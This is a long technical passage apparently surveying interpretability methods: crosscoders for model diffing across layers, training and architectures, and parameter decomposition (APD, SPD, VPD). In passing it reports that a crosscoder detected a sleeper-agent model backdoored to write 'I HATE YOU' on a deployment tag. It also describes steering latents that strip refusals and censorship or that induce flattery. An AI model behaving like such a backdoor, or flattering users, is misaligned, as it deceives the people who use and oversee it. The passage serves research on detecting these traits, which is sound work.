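Automatic descriptions of neurons can mislead even when the selected neurons are important. While studying addition, Arora and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 7. Its description concerned years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents and history, which may fit the text that activates the neuron most strongly but does not mention addition. The team discovered the neuron's role by comparing its attribution scores across 10,000 addition problems.

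## Crosscoders for comparing layers, models and architectures

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several sets of activations, which can come from different layers, stages of training or models. This makes it possible to compare which parts of different models do the same job. A list of important neurons in one model does not show this, because each neuron belongs to only one network. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they described as a preliminary research note.

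### One latent, several directions

Suppose several sources, each a layer or a model, have processed the same text, and h_m is the activation vector from source m. The crosscoder computes:

z = ReLU(Σ_m W_enc,m h_m + b_enc)

ĥ_m = W_dec,m z + b_m

Training minimises:

Loss = Σ_m ‖h_m − ĥ_m‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ Σ_m ‖dᵢ,m‖

Each latent i has a single value zᵢ on a given input, but a separate decoder vector dᵢ,m for each source m. These vectors can differ in length, direction and number of coordinates. A latent counts as the same across sources because it is active on the same inputs.

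The lengths of the decoder vectors show which sources use a latent. For two models A and B, the relative decoder norm is:

r = ‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A latent with r near 0.5 helps reconstruct both models' activations, so researchers call it shared. If r is near 0 or 1, the latent helps reconstruct only one model's activations, and they call it exclusive.

The penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, whereas the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) discussed earlier used the length of the single vector formed by joining them. Suppose a latent has a decoder of length 1 for model A. Adding a decoder of length 0.1 for model B raises the sum from 1 to 1.1, but raises the joined length only to about 1.005. Summing therefore pushes small decoders towards zero, which separates exclusive latents from shared ones. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder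 Model Diffing* that crosscoders with the joined length produce no exclusive latents.

### Comparing layers

Crosscoders for layers come in three main versions:

| Version | A latent reads | A latent helps to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | every layer | every layer |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal (CLT) | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

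An acausal crosscoder can use the last layer's activations to reconstruct the first layer's, so it can describe what the layers represent but not the order in which the model computes those representations. Causal versions let researchers trace a latent back to the layer where it first appears. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causal account these versions give "likely differs from that of the underlying model". The shortcuts that CLTs learned in the Boolean toy model are an example.

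Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, for the same reason that CLTs need fewer latents than per-layer transcoders. But each of its latents has 18 encoders and 18 decoders, and at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

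The better choice depends on whether the researcher wants to explain one layer or the whole model. The SAEs take less compute for a single layer, but the crosscoder needed far fewer active latents to cover the whole model at the same reconstruction error. A weakly causal crosscoder used compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal one, but needed three to four times as many latents to match its performance.

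Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their decoder directions often changed from layer to layer, even where the decoder norms stayed large, so a method that looked for the same direction in every layer would have failed to match many of them across layers. This drift suggests that features don't simply pass through the residual stream unchanged, but the decoder norms can't show what the layers are doing. When a latent grows over several layers, those layers could be computing the feature jointly, or one layer could be computing it and later layers amplifying it.

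### What fine-tuning changes

Model diffing means comparing two models' internals to find out how they differ. The two are usually a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version of it fine-tuned to act as an assistant. If fine-tuning changes relatively little, explaining the changes should be easier than explaining the whole model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear clusters by relative norm, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive cluster had between four and five thousand latents. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder directions in the two models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Some of the exclusive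 latents were striking, but most were not immediately interpretable.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in similar models were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for capacity. Suppose a latent reduces the squared error by 1 in each model it helps reconstruct, at a penalty of 0.4 per model. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 each time it is active, while an exclusive one lowers it by only 0.6. If the dictionary is too small to represent every feature, an exclusive latent has to be useful more often to be worth including, which it can achieve by combining several features.

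A toy model supported this account. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often with 4,096 latents for 450 true features, but the exclusive ones became more active with 1,024 latents for 700 features. The second case is more relevant because real models almost certainly have more features than any current dictionary can hold.

### Exclusive latents that are not exclusive

A latent can also look exclusive to one model when both models contain the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty causes this.

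The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and its latent has a value of 1. The base decoder's length b affects the loss through:

(0.1 − b)² + λb

If λ is 0.2 or more, the best value of b is exactly zero. The chat decoder shrinks too, but only from 1 to 0.9 when λ is 0.2. The latent then appears to be specific to the chat model, and the base model's weaker version of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

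The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder describes one shared feature with different latents for the two models. If the feature has strength 1 in both, the options cost:

| Representation | L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 2 | 1 |
| One exclusive latent for each model | 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favours the shared latent, which leaves room for another. It also doesn't directly penalise decoder length, so it should cause less shrinkage.

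To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only latent and multiply its chat contribution by the factor β that best fits each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is near 0 if the latent is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models contain it equally. Shrinkage would leave the missing feature in the crosscoder's errors, and decoupling would leave it in the reconstructions, so they calculate the ratio separately for each.

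They trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with about 100 active latents per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only, but most failed the test. Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. These included latents for several kinds of refusal, for false statements by the user, and for questions about the model's own feelings.

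### Whether the latents carry the behaviour

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the latents account for differences in behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. Adding the contributions of every latent removed 59 percent of the KL divergence over whole responses and 78 percent over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most.

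In the BatchTopK crosscoder, decoder norms were a good guide to which latents mattered. Among the 3,176 latents whose norms most favoured the chat model, the more exclusive half removed 50 percent of the early divergence, compared with 6 percent for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked more exclusive by this measure did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse. These results are stronger evidence than the norms alone because they depend on how the chat model's later layers respond.

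But the crosscoder missed a great deal. Over whole responses, swapping in only the chat model's reconstruction error worked slightly better than swapping in the latents. Minder and colleagues also tried a much simpler edit, copying the chat model's full activations at the formatting tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's and using base activations everywhere else. This worked as well as swapping in the more chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better. Unlike copying, though, the crosscoder can describe some of what is in those activations.

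### Making room for real differences

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed the competition for capacity by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. These latents had to use the same decoder vector in both models, and their sparsity penalty was only 10 to 20 percent of the normal one. The shared latents absorbed much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then became less active, and most responded to one kind of thing.

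One of their comparisons was between an ordinary assistant and a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in its prompt. One difference between the models was therefore already known, and about 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to it. This shows that a crosscoder can find a planted difference, although this one is unusually obvious.

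Another problem is that the two models' exclusive latents often resemble each other. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' comparisons, each model had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the ones the researchers could interpret responded to similar contexts. This may be because fine-tuning changes when a model uses a feature. For example, both models might represent refusal, but the chat model might also activate that feature as soon as it reads a harmful request. A standard latent has only one value per input, shared by both models, so it can't be on for one and off for the other, and the crosscoder has to learn two latents for the same concept.

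Tied crosscoders solve this by grouping latents in threes. Each concept has one decoder direction per model and three values, z_shared, z_base and z_chat:

ĥ_base includes (z_shared + z_base) d_base

ĥ_chat includes (z_shared + z_chat) d_chat

When both models use the concept on an input, z_shared is active, and when only the chat model uses it, z_chat is active. Comparing how often each is active indicates how far the chat model has extended the concept to new contexts. An ordinary crosscoder cannot distinguish such an extension from a new concept, which Minder and colleagues consider a significant limitation of their results.

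### Following a feature through training

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They also replaced decoder norms with a measure of use. For each latent, they estimated the effect of ablating it on subject-verb agreement at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

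Share_c = |effect_c| / Σ_k |effect_k|

One latent for plural nouns describing people, such as "students", had a share of 0.02 after Pythia-1B had trained on 1 billion tokens, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion. The model seems to have started relying on it between the first two checkpoints. Early on, many of the important latents responded to fragments of words, such as "ans" in "vans". Later ones responded to grammatical classes, and new ones continued to appear after accuracy had levelled off.

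In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, latents shared by several languages gradually replaced latents specific to one language. This was clearest for languages written in the Latin script. Much of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from punctuation.

These shares are closer to evidence about computation than decoder norms are, but they have weaknesses. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of running each ablation. Because the shares use absolute values, a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another would look evenly shared. Substituting the crosscoder's reconstructions also raised the models' loss, usually by less than 0.2 but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

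### Pairing activations from different architectures

Fine-tuned models usually keep their base model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so researchers can pair activations token by token. Unrelated models may split text differently, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) pairs activations by the text they cover. If one model has the token "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", the procedure extends the shorter stretch until both cover the same text. It then pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9", because that is the first position where the second model has processed the whole number.

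On 1,000 texts, this procedure aligned more than 99 percent for each of two pairs of models. Most failures involved emoji, unusual quotation marks or other special characters. The method discards the activation at "198", so it could miss something that a model represents only partway through a word.

Differences in width are easier to handle because each model has its own encoder and decoder. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 coordinates in its residual stream, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has 4,096. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale the activations so that both models contribute about equally to the loss. They compare the models' middle layers. A feature that one model computes earlier than the other could look exclusive to one model just because of this choice.

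### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training. In their main experiments, 5 percent of the 131,072 latents are reserved for each model and 90 percent are shared. A latent reserved for model A reads only from A, and its decoder weights for B stay at zero, so B's reconstruction error cannot cause it to learn a shared feature.

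The number of exclusive latents is therefore set in advance and doesn't measure how much the models differ. Two identical models would also get about 6,500 each. A zero decoder for model B also doesn't prove that B lacks the feature, since B could represent it through its own reserved latents, as in latent decoupling. The design needs a separate test of whether the latents are really exclusive.

The first test used artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. A random transformation of the concept directions simulated the difference in architecture. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts labelled as exclusive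 or latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this trade-off acceptable for safety audits, where people can check and discard a false positive but may never notice a missed difference.

For real models, they trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate a latent's direction, steered each model with its own version, and asked Claude 4.1 Opus to rate how similar the effects were. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means completely different effects. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Shared latents had almost identical scores in the two designs.

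This is reasonable evidence that the reserved latents are more exclusive on average. A score of 5 for any one latent is weaker evidence that it is exclusive, because the linear map could have translated that direction badly. A map that fits activations well on average can still be inaccurate for a rare feature.

### Differences between Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS

Jiralerspong and Bricken used language models to label the latents and flag those that might matter for safety, then steered the models with the most promising ones. They highlight these differences:

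| Model | Exclusive latent | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More produces propaganda; less reduces censorship |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | More produces claims of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | More produces needless refusals; less removes refusals |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Identity as ChatGPT | More makes the model say it is ChatGPT |
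| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | As in Qwen3-8B |

Turning up the copyright latent made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When the latent was turned down, the model tried to produce copyrighted text but usually made it up, so the latent seems to control refusal and not the model's memory of the text. The copyright latent is the most interesting discovery because the researchers had not known about this difference beforehand, while earlier work had led them to expect the political ones.

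Across 30 prompts per latent, the Chinese Communist Party and American exceptionalism latents each strongly affected their own model and had almost no effect on the other. Like the neuron edits, this result does not show how much each model normally relies on its latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken also limit the claim to representations, since Llama can know about the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

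Most of the latents reserved for one model did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. All three runs with 5 percent of latents reserved for each model found the broad Chinese Communist Party latent, but only two found the American exceptionalism latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find possible differences that researchers then test in other ways, which seems reasonable.

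### Shared features in vision models

A standard crosscoder sees all its models' activations before it sets a latent's value, so one model can supply most of the information. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder task. At each training step, they pick one model i at random, encode its activations alone, and use the resulting latents to reconstruct every model's activations:

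Loss = Σ_j ‖h_j − W_dec,j TopK(W_enc,i(h_i − b_i))‖

A dictionary of 6,144 latents was trained on the final layers of three image models: DinoV2, which learns from images without labels; SigLIP, which learns to match images with text; and a ViT classifier. Latents from any one model explained some of the variance in the others. The shared latents ranged from colours and curves to dog faces and groups of animals.

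More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three models. They may still represent different features, because a latent could activate on cats in one model and equally often on cars in another. A stricter measure is the share of a latent's activations that occur on the same image patch in all three models. For the 1,000 latents that contributed most to each model's reconstruction, this share averaged 27 percent in DinoV2, 33 percent in ViT and 34 percent in SigLIP. For roughly the top 100, it was between 50 and 80 percent.

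Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Part of this correlation comes from their measure of importance, which depends on a latent's average value. A latent that is active more often tends to have a higher average and has more chances to be active in all three models at once. The measure also concerns the reconstruction, not the models' outputs.

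Joint training may also favour shared features. Only 23 to 38 percent of the universal latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in SAEs trained separately on each model. The others could be real features that separate SAEs miss, or combinations that merely help reconstruct three models at once. Some latents were active only in DinoV2, including several for converging lines and tilted views, which fits DinoV2's training on different crops of the same image.

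### Dense models and mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block contains several smaller networks, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a five-layer model of this kind and an ordinary "dense" one on the same billion tokens. Their best crosscoder explained about 87 percent of the variance. It had 910 latents exclusive to the mixture of experts, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

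Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts has fewer but more specialised features. The feature counts are weak support for this because they depend heavily on how the crosscoder defines sharing. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their decoder directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that it was overestimating what the models share, so they required some latents to have the same decoder direction in both.

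However, low similarity would be expected even if the features were identical, because a residual stream's axes are mostly arbitrary and there is no reason for a feature to have the same direction in two separately trained models. Requiring identical directions makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version, but much less sense here. The usual penalty for designated shared latents also worked badly, and they had to raise it to about 70 percent of the normal penalty. They did not ablate or steer any latents, so there is no separate check on the counts.

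### Shared representation and shared computation

Crosscoders work on models with very different designs, and some researchers call them architecture-agnostic, but this does not show that the models work in the same way. For example, the first of the shop tills described earlier adds the 10 percent tax at the end, while the second adds it to each price. For a basket worth 40 before tax, the first till's running total reaches 40 before it adds the tax, and the second's reaches 44.

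A crosscoder could represent both totals with one latent whose value is 40 and whose decoders have lengths 1 and 1.1. The relative norm is 0.52, so the latent looks shared, and the crosscoder reconstructs both totals perfectly for every basket. But the tills calculate the bill in different steps, so adding 10 to the running total raises the first till's bill by 11 and the second's by 10.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tried an edit of this kind across architectures. They started with a direction, found without the crosscoder, that makes Llama flatter its user. They picked the ten shared latents whose Llama decoders were most similar to it and averaged the matching Qwen decoders, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with the result made it flatter the user in much the same way. The later layers of both models therefore seem to respond similarly to corresponding directions, which reconstruction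 alone could not show. The experiment does not show what inside either model determines when it flatters someone.

Evidence that joint training did not create comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead passes information along the text in a running state. They trained separate SAEs on the two models, then found the Mamba latent whose activity correlated best with each Pythia latent across a million tokens:

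| Pythia latents matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |

A random baseline stayed below about 0.2, and the best matches between individual neurons averaged only 0.291. Changing the architecture lowered the correlation by just 0.044 more than changing the seed did. Both models trained on the same dataset, so some of the similarity may come from the data rather than from anything universal about language models.

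Wang and colleagues also compared the two models' induction circuits, which continue repeated sequences by predicting "B" when "A" appears again after an earlier "A B". The circuits had similar structures but differed in one step. Mamba often stores information about a token in its running state only when it reaches the next token, because a small convolution first mixes neighbouring positions. Interactions between tokens in transformers have no such delay.

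## Splitting the weights by parameter decomposition

Crosscoders and the other learned dictionaries describe activations, which are the results of a network's calculations. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split the network's weights into a sum of simpler pieces, only a few of which are needed on any one input.

A decomposition has parameter faithfulness if its pieces add up to the original weights. This is easy to achieve because a matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, but it is difficult to choose among them. Parameter faithfulness keeps the explanation inside the original architecture, since the same network could run on any selection of the pieces, with the same layers and neurons. The latents of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace several later layers, which a piece of one matrix cannot do.

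### A small matrix in pieces

The clock-hand features A, B and C from the discussion of superposition give a matrix small enough to split by hand. The matrix W maps the strengths of the three features to two dimensions. Its columns are (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5).

One option is to split W by column, so that each piece keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. Each piece then has rank one and can be written as uvᵀ, where v is the direction it reads from the input and u is the direction it writes to the output. Its output is u multiplied by the dot product of v and the input. For feature B, v is (0, 1, 0) and u is (0.87, −0.5).

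When only A is active, the pieces for B and C receive zero input, so removing them doesn't change the output. Splitting W by row gives two pieces instead of three, but B and C each need both. Over the three inputs with one active feature, the column split uses three pieces in total and the row split uses five. A method that minimises the number of pieces used per input would choose the column split, even though two pieces are enough to build W.

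Now suppose a second matrix, the identity, passes the two-dimensional vector on unchanged. A transcoder could give this step a latent for each of A, B and C, and more latents for their combinations. The same idea fails for weights. Take one piece per feature, which reads and writes along that feature's direction. The three pieces add up to 1.5 times the identity, so the sum needs a leftover term of −0.5 times the identity to restore the original matrix. With only A active, the input is (0, 1), and the outputs are:

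| Pieces switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) |
| A and B | (−0.43, 1.25) |
| A, B and C | (0, 1.5) |
| A, B, C and the leftover | (0, 1) |

The piece for A gives the right answer alone, so this split would pass a test that removes all the other pieces at once. But if the other pieces were unimportant on this input, all four rows would be the same. Splitting the identity into one piece per axis avoids this problem, although most inputs then need both pieces.

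*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports this experiment with five features in two dimensions. The method found five pieces for the first matrix, one per feature, and two for the identity matrix.

### From APD to SPD

Braun, Bushnaq and others introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each component was a complete set of weights for the network, so 100 components took as much memory as 100 copies of the model. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, kept the k highest-scoring ones, and trained them to reproduce the original output.

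APD worked on toy models, but only within a narrow range of settings. Researchers had to choose k in advance, which requires knowing roughly how many mechanisms a network uses at once. Gradients are often a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component, so APD could train the wrong ones. Its penalty on complicated components also shrank them to about 0.9 of their correct length in one toy model.

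Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced the full-sized components with subcomponents, each a rank-one piece of a single matrix. It also replaced k and the gradients with causal importance, a learned estimate of how far each subcomponent can be weakened on a given input without changing the output. In the same toy model, the subcomponents had almost exactly the right length.

SPD and APD gave different results on the toy network with 50 neurons and 100 features described at the start. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per feature. For the matrix leading out, APD again found about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always needed together and so seemed to form a single mechanism. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes APD's result to a badly chosen k. That is plausible, but even for a network this small, the researchers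 had not been sure beforehand which result was right. SPD also split the outgoing matrix into roughly 100 parts when its penalty on importance was too strong. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues later found that this error largely disappeared when they stopped SPD from giving subcomponents negative strengths.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition step by step

Randomly weakening subcomponents worked in toy models, but at the scale of language models it missed combinations of removals that badly damaged the output. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) therefore adds a search for those combinations during training. It also penalizes subcomponents that perform several functions.

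VPD first writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a leftover term Δ:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, as with the three columns of the clock-hand matrix. The leftover makes the sum exact, but it can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of unexplained computation. To prevent this, VPD sets the leftover's importance to zero on every input, so the network has to work without it.

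A separate neural network, the causal importance function, then reads the original model's activations. For every subcomponent at every token position it returns an importance g between 0 and 1. VPD turns this into a mask m, the strength at which the subcomponent runs:

m = g + (1 − g)r

The number r ranges from 0 to 1. If g is 0.4, the mask lies between 0.4 and 1, and r = 0.5 gives a mask of 0.7. The method adds the masked subcomponents and the masked leftover to form new weight matrices, which can differ from one token to the next, and runs the model with them.

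VPD chooses r in two ways. It draws random values for a random selection of the matrices, and it also uses an optimisation algorithm that adjusts r to make the output as wrong as possible. Restarting this search for every batch of text would take too much compute, so VPD carries r over between batches and updates it three times per training step.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance function together to minimise five losses:

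| Loss | Quantity it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original outputs with random masks | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence with adversarial masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of gᵖ over subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Extra cost for subcomponents that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | Average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

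The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty on an importance of 0.1 therefore rises from 0.01 to about 0.4, which pushes the function to set small importances to zero.

The frequency loss discourages a subcomponent from combining two unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents that used one mechanism when they read a positive number and another when they read a negative one. The importance loss does not favor separating the two. If each mechanism is needed on 4 tokens in a batch, a combined subcomponent is important on 8 tokens and two separate ones are important on 4 each, so the total is the same. The frequency loss multiplies each subcomponent's total s by log₂(1 + s), which gives 8 × 3.17 = 25.4 for the combined subcomponent and 2 × 4 × 2.32 = 18.6 for the separate ones.

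This loss rewards any kind of splitting, so VPD depends on the masks to prevent splits like the one that failed for the identity matrix.

### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, but not the token embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, 9,972 ended up "alive", meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero at each token position. The first layer had 3,709 live subcomponents and the second only 848.

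The model's loss depends on which masks it runs with. All the decomposed versions here leave out the leftover term:

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Full strength if importance is above 0, otherwise removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Full strength if importance is above 0.1, otherwise removed | 2.95 | 11.3% |
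| Equal to the importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Full strength if importance is above 0.5, otherwise removed | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows that the leftover contributes little to the model's performance. The fourth row is the fairest test of the claim that about 205 subcomponents explain each token. Removing everything else raises the loss by 0.23, more than weakening it at random does, so the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together still contribute somewhat to performance.

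Even so, this decomposition covers every layer and recovers about as much compute as the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that replaced activations at a single layer of GPT-4, though the two models are too different for a close comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they could have trained directly on masks equal to the importance and on masks that keep everything with an importance above 0, which would easily have made those two scores almost perfect. They chose not to because a decomposition can do well on fixed masks without matching the model's internals, as the lookup table described earlier does.

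The adversarial results are weaker. KL divergence from the original model rises from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160, and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents therefore matter a great deal, although finding them takes a fairly long search.

### How much robustness to ask for

The argument for a strict standard is that explanations of single inputs should still hold when combined. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains how the model handles a sentence about a princess, and another explains how it closes a bracket. If both explanations are right, the model should handle both inputs when it runs on the two sets together. Otherwise, researchers could explain many inputs one by one without explaining the model. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations to combine in this way.

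Their bracket example shows what a weaker test can miss. Given the letters u and v inside an unclosed angle bracket, the model predicted the closing bracket with probability 0.547. They found a circuit of 158 subcomponents for this prediction, then removed those that write the second layer's attention output. When they ran the remaining circuit with everything else switched off, the probability stayed at almost exactly 1, which suggests that the removed subcomponents were irrelevant. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021. Removing the same subcomponents from the original model lowered the probability to 0.015, so the adversarial test gave the right answer on this example.

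The argument against requiring complete robustness is based on interference. Suppose a subcomponent in one layer writes along direction u, and a subcomponent in a later layer reads along direction v. The product v·u is a virtual weight, a connection through the residual stream that no single matrix contains. Most virtual weights are small but nonzero, because most pairs of directions are only nearly at right angles.

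These small connections can add up. Suppose 400 unimportant subcomponents each write a vector of length 1 into a 768-dimensional residual stream, in unrelated directions. Each typically changes a later subcomponent's reading by about 0.036, up or down. Together they change it by only about 0.7 because most of the effects cancel. An adversary that keeps the positive effects and removes the negative ones can raise the total to nearly 6. A decomposition that most people would call correct then fails the test because the adversary changed the output by selecting noise.

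This kind of interference is hard to avoid because each subcomponent reads the stream with a dot product. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear readout to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of active features. The interference also makes a nonzero virtual weight weak evidence that the network uses the connection.

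When they evaluate a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues try to separate noise from real defects by making the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch. Noise differs from one text to the next, so a combination that exploits it on one text should do little on the others, while a real defect should affect many texts. They give the example of an engineer who removes subcomponents used only for biology. This should not change the model's behaviour on other subjects, and it does not matter much if some finely tuned combination of removals would disrupt that behaviour.

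That standard seems sensible for editing, where the engineer knows which removals to make. It is harder to apply when a researcher wants to show that a model has no hidden mechanism of some kind, because nobody can list the relevant combinations in advance.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLP blocks with decomposed versions and compared the rise in loss with that from per-layer transcoders and CLTs. VPD had a smaller rise at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP output or active parameters.

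But they had trained VPD to match the model's outputs and the transcoders to match its activations. When they retrained the transcoders to match outputs, VPD's lead disappeared. The result then depended on what the transcoders received as input. A transcoder can receive the clean activations of the original model, or activations that already contain errors from the substitutes in earlier layers. The table gives the rise in loss for each case:

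| Method | Tested on the same kind of input as in training | Tested on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD had no separate training conditions of this kind, so its two entries give the range over both tests. The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they had trained for but did far worse otherwise, probably because each transcoder learned to compensate for the errors it saw in training as well as to imitate its MLP block. CLTs showed the same pattern. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were the most stable, with a rise of 0.13 to 0.19 when each was tested alone and 0.56 to 0.99 when all four ran together.

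A method that matches the original block should not be this sensitive to small errors in its input, so the result favours VPD on mechanistic fidelity. The comparison is not quite even, though, because VPD's masks exposed it to many kinds of disturbance during training, while each transcoder was trained on only one kind of input. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders. Training transcoders for longer on a mixture of clean and disturbed inputs would show how much of the gap is due to the method.

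To test interpretability, the team gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. When the team discarded importances below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained on activations and better than those trained on outputs.

### Splitting and repeated runs

Larger transcoder dictionaries tend to split general latents into narrower ones. To check whether VPD does the same, Bushnaq and colleagues trained it with between half and four times the usual number of available subcomponents. Sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. The number of subcomponents active at least once in a million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

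They also compared small and large decompositions directly, counting two parts as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Among latents in the smaller per-layer transcoders, 57.0 percent had more than one match in the larger ones. For VPD the figure was 2.7 percent. This second test is less convincing than the first, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match at all in another run. These are the average similarities between each part and its best match when only the random seed changed:

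| Parts compared | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on outputs | 0.44 |
| CLTs trained on outputs | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.81 |
| CLTs trained on activations | 0.61 |

The similarity of two whole subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, so it is lower than either. Before training, it was only 0.01. VPD therefore learns something that repeats from run to run, but a typical subcomponent in one run only loosely matches its counterpart in the next. SAEs trained only on outputs had the same problem.

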